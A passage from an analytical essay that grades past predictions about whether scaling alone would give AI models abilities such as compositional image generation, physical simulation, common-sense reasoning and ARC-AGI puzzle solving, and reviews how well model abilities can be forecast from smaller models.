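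So the claim that composition improves with size alone held over that range, but composition didn't improve enough to win the bet. Parti passed two of the five prompts by Alexander's own count, which was probably generous, and it still put bananas on a plate that was supposed to have none. Nobody seems to have trained a much larger Parti by the same method.

Which part of the system grows also matters. Imagen uses one network, the text encoder, to encode the prompt and others to generate the image. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), who built it, found that enlarging the text encoder improved the match between image and prompt much more than enlarging the main image-generating network. This supports another of Alexander's guesses, that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems.

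Captions on the web rarely say where things in a picture are or what color they are, so they give an image generator little training in such details. Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, trained a separate model to write detailed descriptions of pictures, then used these for 95 percent of DALL-E 3's training captions. They also trained otherwise identical generators on original and rewritten captions, and those trained on the rewritten captions produced pictures that matched their prompts better. DALL-E 3 included other improvements that the team didn't test separately. Under the rule that scale changes only the amount, detailed machine-written captions count as a new kind of data rather than as scale.

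Until March 2025, ChatGPT passed requests for pictures to DALL-E 3. OpenAI then replaced it with a generator built into GPT-4o, which had learned from text and images together. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) classes OpenAI's current image models as autoregressive, meaning that they produce a picture piece by piece. Parti had already worked this way, but combining the approach with a leading language model was new. OpenAI hasn't published the size of DALL-E 3 or GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale rather than the new design.

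Open models allow a better comparison. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 800 new prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Each prompt has three to ten parts, which can be objects, attributes, numbers or relations. People checked the pictures made from about half of the prompts. The table combines some of the results with the published size of each drawing network.

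| Generator | Year | Parameters | Parts correct | Whole prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 0.9 billion | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 2.6 billion | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 2 billion | 64.5% | 14.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 8 billion | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 20 billion | 82.0% | 26.8% |

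Whole-prompt accuracy more than tripled between the second and third rows, although the drawing network got smaller. The newer model had a different design, was trained partly on machine-written captions and used a much larger network to process the prompt. Making the drawing network four times larger after that hardly changed whole-prompt accuracy. Qwen-Image is even larger and did much better, but its developers also changed the data and the way the model processes text.

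Alexander's bet named an ability and a date but no method, and it *held with added methods*. His prediction of a larger but otherwise unchanged DALL-E gets the grade *arrived by another method*, because the OpenAI models that improved on DALL-E 2 were not "basically no different", and DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. Commenters who had expected these prompts to need an entirely new paradigm beyond language models were also wrong, since a language model that could draw was enough. Vitor's own claim *cannot be graded*, because he spoke of "truly" solving the problem and five pictures can't show whether a model has done that.

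### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they or variants of them could have entered the training data. He also argued that a developer can fix any known failure with extra examples. Marcus then wrote a new prompt for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure when he added a newspaper headline, a raven and a key to a picture of a fox.

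The prompts being public doesn't seem to explain the progress on its own. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT 17 prompts that he or Marcus had first used in 2022, and allowed it two corrections on each. In November 2024, after the prompts had been public for two years, it failed 11 of them. In July 2025, with the new generator, it failed four of those 11. It still couldn't draw an airplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own, or a bicycle without wheels but with an intact chain.

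Kamath and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they wrote their prompts after developers had trained most of the models. No generator could have memorized the answers, yet accuracy on whole prompts rose about tenfold in three years.

Their results also help to explain why failures remain easy to find. When a language model had expanded the prompts beforehand, Qwen-Image got 85.3 percent of the parts right but only 35.8 percent of whole prompts. If its errors were independent, it would get about 62 percent of three-part prompts right (0.853³) and 20 percent of ten-part prompts (0.853¹⁰), or 38 percent on average over the test, which is close to the actual figure. A generator can therefore be fairly good at every part of a description and still get most long descriptions wrong. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) similarly found that difficulty depends mainly on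 how many rules apply to particular objects, and less on prompt length.

An image model has since drawn Marcus's most famous test case, a horse riding an astronaut. In *Horse rides astronaut*, from 2022, he described how Imagen kept putting the astronaut on the horse. A Google researcher got the right picture by rewording the prompt, and Marcus concluded that the fault lay in the connection between language and images. In *Image generation*, from June 2025, he reported that Imagen 4 still failed four times out of four. But the programmer Simon Willison has shown a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0, a 2026 model, in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle.

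Image models still fail at some simple requests. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg, and the model removed a different leg. Abraham and colleagues asked two leading generators and two open ones to draw arrangements of colored blocks that followed rules such as placing a sphere behind every cube. The best result fell from 84 percent with one rule to 20 percent with several.

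For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that they expected current generators to fail, such as a request for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. A picture scores only if it meets every hard requirement. The last column covers prompts about physics, such as jets of water that leave a tank at different heights and should land at different distances.

| System | All prompts | Physical consistency |
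|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (2026) | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| The same, with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing a program | 40.5% | 25.6% |

The prompts are deliberately hard, so these scores are a poor guide to everyday use. The differences between rows are more informative. The same image generator scored more than twice as high when a language model rewrote the prompt. On prompts that require a hidden calculation, like the dice, its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent, presumably because the language model worked out the numbers and the generator only had to draw them. Rewriting didn't help on spatial and three-dimensional prompts. GPT-6 Astra did best without using an image generator, though its pictures were less attractive.

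Size made almost no difference within the open model families that Hu and colleagues tested. Three versions of Sana, with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, scored 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0 percent. Real differences can go undetected when scores are that low, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between versions of Stable Diffusion.

Marcus predicted in 2025 that counterexamples evident "even to a teenager" would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. This *cannot be graded* until then. Such counterexamples are still easy to find as of late 2026, but his explanation is more doubtful, because rewriting the prompt with a language model has been one of the most effective remedies.

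### Video models as simulators

A video generator has to show how a scene changes as well as what is in it. If it could do this correctly for any scene, it would in effect contain a simulator of the physical world. OpenAI's February 2024 report introducing its video generator Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*, called scaling such models "a promising path" towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

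Sora is a diffusion model built on a transformer. OpenAI showed the same clip from versions trained with a base amount of compute, four times as much and 32 times as much, and the picture went from a blur to a convincing dog in the snow. In other clips, people looked the same after someone walked in front of them, and scenes kept their shape as the camera moved. OpenAI wrote that it had not built in any rules about objects or space and that these properties were "purely phenomena of scale". It acknowledged that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

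A video model may produce a convincing clip because it has learned a law of motion or because it was trained on thousands of similar clips. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) separated the two explanations in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They used a simple simulator to make videos of balls that move at constant speed, collide or fall along a curve, and trained video models of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million of these videos. Each model was given the first few frames of a video and generated the rest, and the researchers measured the speed of the balls in its output.

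When the test videos used speeds and sizes from the training range, larger models and more data made the error very small. Outside that range, the error was roughly ten times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. A ball moving at constant speed follows about the simplest physical law, and a model that had learned that law would also accurately predict the motion of a slightly faster ball.

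Kang and colleagues concluded from the mistakes that the models imitate the most similar training example, matching color first, then size, speed and shape. A model trained on slow and fast balls, but none in between, tended to make a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down towards one of the training speeds. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. The researchers built scenes from several kinds of objects. When they increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 to 10 percent on scene types the model had not seen. In these tests, the variety of scenes mattered more than the number of videos.

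Supporters of OpenAI's view can reasonably reply that these models were tiny and were trained only on colored shapes. The internet contains videos of balls moving at every speed, so a model trained on it would seldom have to go beyond the range of its training data. That would be good enough for making films, but less useful for predicting events that nobody has recorded, which is one of the main reasons to want a simulator. For the laws and sizes that Kang and colleagues tested, the claim that models learn the law itself through scale gets the grade *not arrived*.

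Tests on real scenes also found that video models can produce realistic-looking clips that get the physics wrong. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 situations, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and had video models continue each one from its opening. Their score compares where, when and how much things move, and 100 percent means that a model's clip matches the real one as closely as two real recordings of the same event match each other. The best model scored 29.5 percent. Sora scored 10 percent, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones. The score penalizes a plausible continuation that differs from the filmed one, which may be unfair to some models, but there is little ambiguity about what should happen in the domino scene.

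Newer video models are clearly better. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Veo 3 to solve small mazes by generating a video of the solution. It solved 78 percent of them within ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released months earlier. Google hasn't said how much larger Veo 3 is or what else changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

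In 2026, image generators scored low on GenOlympiad's physics prompts, even though nothing in a still picture has to move. The best of them, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, met all the requirements on 13.8 percent of the prompts. GPT-Image-2.5's score tripled when a language model rewrote the prompts, so much of the knowledge that the generator failed to apply was available to a model trained largely on text.

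OpenAI's statement about a promising path *cannot be graded*, since it gives no size, date or test for a general simulator. The stronger remark, that Sora's consistency came purely from scale, *cannot be graded* either, because OpenAI published neither the model's size nor the amount of data. The same report says that Sora was trained with detailed machine-written captions, a method that had helped DALL-E 3.

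## How did the experts who said scale would not be enough do?

Only a few of the scale-alone claims so far have held without qualification, but that record means little unless it is compared with the sceptics' record. If the sceptics did worse, a planner would still do better to listen to the enthusiasts.

Sceptics have made three claims that are easy to confuse: that a kind of system would never gain an ability, that it would not gain it without a new method, and that it would not gain it soon. The grades below describe the ability that the sceptic doubted. A claim of "never" is right only if the ability has *not arrived*. A claim of "not without a new method" is also right if the ability *arrived by another method*, and partly right if the claim for scale *held with added methods*. Whether a claim of "not soon" is right depends only on the date.

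### What most experts believed

In mid-2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked language researchers whether they agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 percent agreed. Respondents guessed, on average, that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree. This was the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement on any question in the survey.

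The survey results cover 327 people with at least two recent publications, about 5 percent of those eligible. Among these respondents, 73 percent were academics, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter.

It is too early in the century to grade the claim itself. The survey also asked what else language systems would need, and those answers now look poor. Half of the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar. Today's leading models use no such representations. The reasoning models of 2024 did need another kind of training, beyond making the models of 2022 larger, so the majority may have been right that something was missing, though many of them were wrong about what it was.

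The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a broader question in a survey for its 2025 report. According to The Decoder, 475 mostly academic researchers took part, and 76 percent of those who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body, so far fewer than 475 people may have answered the scaling question too. "Current approaches" included reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so the respondents were doubting more than model size. Their view cannot be graded because the question set no date.

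Where researchers work seems to affect their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI than people at the leading companies. Company researchers have money at stake, but they also see results first.

No 2026 survey seems to have repeated the question about scale. The closest is a Stanford report from November 2026, which found that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

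### Sentences that seemed to need common sense

Sceptics have also named specific abilities, which are easier to check. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one example, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and has to say what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The program sees one version, chosen at random, so a guess that doesn't depend on the changed word is right only half the time. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by noticing which words often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast". The remaining sentences seemed to require knowledge of how the world works.

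*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance at a contest in 2016. It also reports that Kocijan reached 72.5 percent with a pre-trained language model in May 2019, and that another team reached 90.1 percent that November. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) identifies the November model as a version of RoBERTa. The model was a transformer with about 355 million parameters and extra training on tens of thousands of similar sentences.

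GPT-3 came close to this score in 2020 without the extra training. Its smallest version got 66 percent and its largest 88 percent. OpenAI found 132 of the test's sentences in the training text, but GPT-3 scored only about 3 points lower on the sentences that didn't overlap with it. For solving the schemas, then, the claim for scale *held with added methods*, and size accounted for much of the gain.

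Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in 2011 that engineers would find brute-force tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. That criticism is fair for a program trained on 40,000 similar sentences, but less convincing for GPT-3, which had no special training for them. And if every test stops counting as a test of common sense once a machine passes it, no result could refute the claim that machines lack common sense.

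### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it.

By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer the question correctly. LeCun was probably right that few people had ever stated the rule. But people write a great deal about trays, carts, trains and earthquakes, and a model can better predict what happens to the glasses on a moving tray if it has learned the rule. Later models may have been trained on his example from the interview, but they also handle versions with other objects. The claim that larger text-trained models would learn such things *held with added methods*, though the added feedback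 training probably taught them little about what happens to objects on a moving table.

LeCun's general argument is still popular. The AAAI report's chapter on robots says that the common sense people leave unstated "can only come from interaction" with the world. Video models are poor at physics, which gives this some support, although, unlike text models, they were trained on plenty of footage of moving objects. LeCun made a more cautious claim in 2025, that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). This claim *cannot be graded*, since he gave no date and nobody is only scaling up LLMs.

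### Marcus's predictions about text

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in August 2020. In one prompt, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person was dead. Marcus and Davis argued that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy.

Later models, which were built with other methods as well as scale, stopped making most of these mistakes, as Alexander found when he tried the prompts again in 2022. We can't grade whether the models have become trustworthy, because Marcus and Davis didn't say how reliable a model would have to be to count as trustworthy.

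Marcus became more specific in 2022. In May he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by the end of 2029 AI would not manage three of these five tasks:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions about the plot and characters of a novel
- work as a cook in any kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of code without bugs for a user who isn't an expert
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

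Marcus deserves credit for a list that others can check. It cannot be graded until 2029, but he may well lose. AI systems have already translated long published proofs into computer-checkable form, and the tasks about films and novels look much easier now than they did in 2022.

In December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out, he predicted that it would solve many of the examples that earlier models had failed on, but would still reason unreliably, invent facts and fall well short of general intelligence. He was right about all of this.

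### The forecast of "banal" models

*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021), by a blogger who signs as nost, was the most careful sceptical forecast of the period. In it, nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but disagreed about how soon those abilities would arrive. If the important abilities depend on the last small reductions in loss, a model might have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ before it became noticeably smarter.

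The evidence for this worry came from OpenAI's own tests. On most tasks, GPT-3 with some examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training for each task. So either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the additional size had added very little. nost thought nobody knew which, and later added a note about research that had found a better way to test such models.

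The essay predicted that larger models would be useful but "banal". They would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but they would remain weak at it compared with their other skills, "and little will come of it". Abstract reasoning has since *arrived by another method*. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the small reasoning model o3-mini on mathematics suggests that nost was roughly right about larger models of the same kind. But a great deal has come of language models' reasoning, including proofs of well-known conjectures. (By the time nost published the draft, in November 2021, it no longer reflected all of the author's views.)

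### Puzzles that nobody can study for

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test in 2019 to measure abstract reasoning directly. The test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on grids of colored squares, at most 30 by 30. Each puzzle usually shows about three examples of an input grid and the correct output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, green lines run across a black grid, and the rule is to color every area they enclose yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, and some of the puzzles are secret, but the rules require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

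Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. By this definition, great skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving the system enough practice. In his view, a language model stores a vast number of small procedures from its training text and retrieves whichever one fits. A larger model stores more of them, but it still fails when a puzzle needs a procedure it hasn't seen. He expected progress to come from systems that search for a new program while they work on a puzzle.

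For five years the scores supported Chollet. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced a prize of more than a million dollars to encourage other approaches. Chollet said at the time that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the whole field towards language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. The claim *cannot be graded*, because nobody can observe what the field would have done otherwise.

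Within a week of the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research used GPT-4o to solve 50 percent of a public set of puzzles. He had the model write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. GPT-4o solved 5 percent on its own, so the gain came from the search Greenblatt built around it.

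In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on secret puzzles, at about $20 each. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5 percent, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. At the same price per token, the second run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle, and Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, later raised its estimate to about $30,000. A person would solve one for around $5. OpenAI had also trained this version on most of the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 scored only about 53 percent at medium effort.

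ARC Prize has since made the test harder twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error, and using fewer actions earns a higher score. The 2026 figures in the table come mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
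|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | | |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5% | | |
| GPT-4.5 (no long reasoning) | February 2025 | 10% | 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% | |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
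| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The table supports Chollet's claim that larger pre-trained models would not solve ARC-AGI, since the ability came from another method. Despite its size, GPT-4.5 solved only one puzzle in ten, two months after o3 had solved at least three-quarters. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters according to its name, solves 87.5 percent of the puzzles, while GPT-3, which was more than six times as large, solved none. Chollet welcomed o3 as a real breakthrough and argued that nobody could have got the same result by putting more compute into GPT-4.

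The case against Chollet is that listeners could reasonably have taken his argument to mean that machines would remain bad at unfamiliar puzzles for years, which was badly wrong. In June 2024 he described language models as a detour. Six months later OpenAI, which he had accused of delaying progress, came close to solving his test by adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to a language model. His next forecast was better. He expected o3 to score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version of o3 scored in the single digits, though the test remained difficult for AI systems for only about a year.

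Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz reported with some surprise that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent in the spring of 2026. By September, GPT-6 had reached 99.9 percent.

Part of this jump came from the way ARC Prize ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored at most 62.7 percent. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and a built-in feature condensed long histories. It then scored 99.9 percent for less money, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Similarly, The Decoder reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, went from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI changed two general settings. The very low scores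 from the spring may therefore have understated what those models could do.

The models themselves also improved greatly, since GPT-6 scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 in the standard setup. OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but it hasn't published GPT-6's size, so outsiders can't tell how much scale contributed.

Before the launch, ARC Prize also expected that a machine might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. GPT-6 needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. People still cost less, since the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for part of a collection of 135 games, or at least $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18. ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 to be AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often has neither. It had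 already said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

### Which kind of scepticism did best

Claims that a system would never learn something did worst. LeCun's example was proved wrong in less than a year, though his reason, that the information wasn't in the text, seemed strong at the time. To show that a system can't learn something, an argument has to rule out every indirect way of learning it, and people are bad at imagining those ways.

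The claim that scale would not be enough without a new method held up best of the three. Chollet was right about this, and so was "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which predicted that new algorithms would be needed. It is also the safest claim, because developers almost always change something else when they enlarge a system, so the improvement can nearly always be credited to some new method. The claim is more useful when the sceptic also says which method will work. The language researchers who expected grammar to be necessary did not do well on this, but Chollet did fairly well, since searching for a solution while working on the puzzle turned out to matter a lot.

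Experts who said that advances would not come soon have a mixed record. Marcus was right about GPT-4 and about invented facts in 2024, and vision models and Go programs are still easy to fool after years of work. But many other sceptics predicted dates that were too late. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, and the median in a similar survey a year later was 2047. The commenters who thought Alexander's image prompts would need a new paradigm also expected success to take longer than it did.

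Even forecasts for the same year can be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. It asked experts to predict the length of software task that AI would complete in 80 percent of attempts by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The same experts' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050.

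In mid-2024, the newsletter AI Snake Oil wrote that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI, and mentioned language models' poor results on unfamiliar tasks. It also warned that AI researchers had been "terrible" at predicting how far a current approach would go or when the next one would arrive. Those poor results were out of date by December. Sceptics had been right that the old method would fail, but this gave them almost no information about how long the new one would take. It took 15 months to reach 40 percent on the MATH benchmark, and six months to get from the launch of Chollet's prize to o3.

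## Can the abilities of larger models be predicted from smaller ones?

Many of the forecasts so far came from expert judgment or from a line drawn through two or three scores. Developers need a better method because a large training run costs too much to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a larger model will perform. This works well for loss, but the record is mixed for particular abilities, which most claims about scale alone concern.

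### From compute to loss to score

The usual forecast has two steps. The first goes from compute to loss with a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one when they designed Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The loss stays above 1.69 however large they get. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla. A model with ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and tokens, would have 3.2 times as many of each and a loss of about 1.86.

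The second step is to predict a test score from the loss. Because scores level off near chance and near 100 percent, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, which is steep only in the middle. On this curve, equal drops in loss multiply the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) by the same factor.

Take an invented test of 250 questions that nobody can answer by guessing. Chinchilla gets 10 right. A smaller model with about a third of the compute and a loss of 1.98 gets 2 right. A drop of 0.04 in loss has therefore raised the odds from 2/248 to 10/240, a factor of about 5.2. The planned model's loss is another 0.08 lower, which is two more drops of the same size:

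odds = 10/240 × 5.17² ≈ 1.11

score = 1.11 / (1 + 1.11) ≈ 53 percent

Now suppose the smaller model had been slightly luckier or unluckier.

| Right answers by the smaller model | Factor per drop of 0.04 | Forecast for the planned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 250 | 10.4 | 82% |
| 2 of 250 | 5.2 | 53% |
| 4 of 250 | 2.6 | 21% |

One or two questions separate a model that fails most of the test from one that passes most of it. Errors in the first step matter as well. If the planned model's loss turns out to be 1.87 instead of 1.86, the score falls from 53 percent to 42 percent. For Chinchilla, which is near the bottom of the curve, the same error would change the score by little more than a point. The first step also assumes that the training method stays the same, and the sudden fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 shows that it may not.

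### Finnveden's curves

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, applied the two steps to OpenAI's results for the eight GPT-3 models. He sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant his guess at the best possible result. He plotted the scores against loss rather than model size. All eight models were trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed, so a plot against size would have understated the benefit of increasing model size and training text together.

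Most categories improved at similar rates. OpenAI's average turned sharply upward at the largest model, partly because ten of the tests were arithmetic, about twice as many as in a typical category. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, the upturn was much milder.

He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices. If developers kept enlarging the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to a million times more compute. He warned that the important part of the forecast was "quite shaky", because it lay far beyond the data.

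Finnveden later checked his extrapolations by adding new models to his graphs without refitting the original curves. He added PaLM in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023.

| Model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE (eight language tests) | Common sense, reading | Completing texts, pronouns, trivia | On trend |
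| GPT-4 | ARC (school science questions) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP (reading with arithmetic) | On trend |

PaLM 2 followed much the same pattern as PaLM. Its place on the graph was uncertain because its size was known only from a press leak.

Finnveden didn't treat the averages as strong evidence, though they look impressive. His weighting of the categories was arbitrary, and for GPT-4 he had only four tests, most of them nearly solved. He also expected two or three years of better methods to lift the new models above a curve fitted to GPT-3, so landing exactly on the curve was slightly disappointing. When he replaced the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues with Chinchilla's, his curves predicted faster progress even before he added any new scores.

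His forecast of the average *held with added methods*, because GPT-4 was more than an enlarged GPT-3. The estimate of 1,000 times or more *cannot be graded*, because it depended on developers continuing to enlarge the same kind of model. They found a method that needed less compute, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than about 300 times GPT-3's compute.

### Averages and single tasks

David Owen tested this kind of forecast more systematically in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 11 model designs at 36 sizes, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. He hid the results of the larger models, fitted an S-curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. For scores averaged over many tasks, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the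 errors grew with larger increases.

Single tasks were harder to predict than averages, because in an average a task that improves early makes up for one that improves late. Owen could predict more than half of the single tasks with an error below 10 percent, but some predictions were far off. A predicted average is little help to somebody who needs to know about one particular task. The method also needed a few models that had already made some progress, for the reason in the example above.

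Owen extrapolated that the average score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, would pass the human level of 80 percent at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This prediction *cannot be graded* with any confidence, because the leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

All of these tests were on finished models, but OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a forecast made shortly after the training run began. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate.

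OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The team averaged the logarithm of the success rate over a group of problems and fitted a power law to it:

average of −log(success rate) = α · *C*^(−*k*)

where *C* is compute and α and *k* are constants. To measure a success rate, one has the model try each problem many times. A small model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts then still provides information, where a single attempt would usually show only a failure.

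The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did. The prediction was very accurate for the group shown in the report and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Both predictions held, for one kind of test and with the hardest problems excluded. OpenAI published them together with the results, so outsiders have to rely on its statement that it made the predictions beforehand.

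### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from many of the same kinds of test. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), they collected tasks on which small models scored at chance and large ones did far better, and argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extrapolating from the small models' scores. They also suggested that further scaling might produce more such abilities, but this claim *cannot be graded* because they didn't say which ones.

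Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump, as it did for GPT-3's sums. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench appeared under only two scoring methods. One required the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest. Schaeffer and his co-authors also produced sudden "abilities" in small vision networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

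This explains many of the jumps, but it only partly solves the forecaster's problem. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the harsh score is often the one that matters, and the forecaster has to convert the smooth measure back into it. This is awkward for multiple-choice questions because a model can give the right option more and more probability and still choose a wrong one whose probability has grown faster. That may be why multiple-choice tasks were among those with the largest prediction errors in Owen's study.

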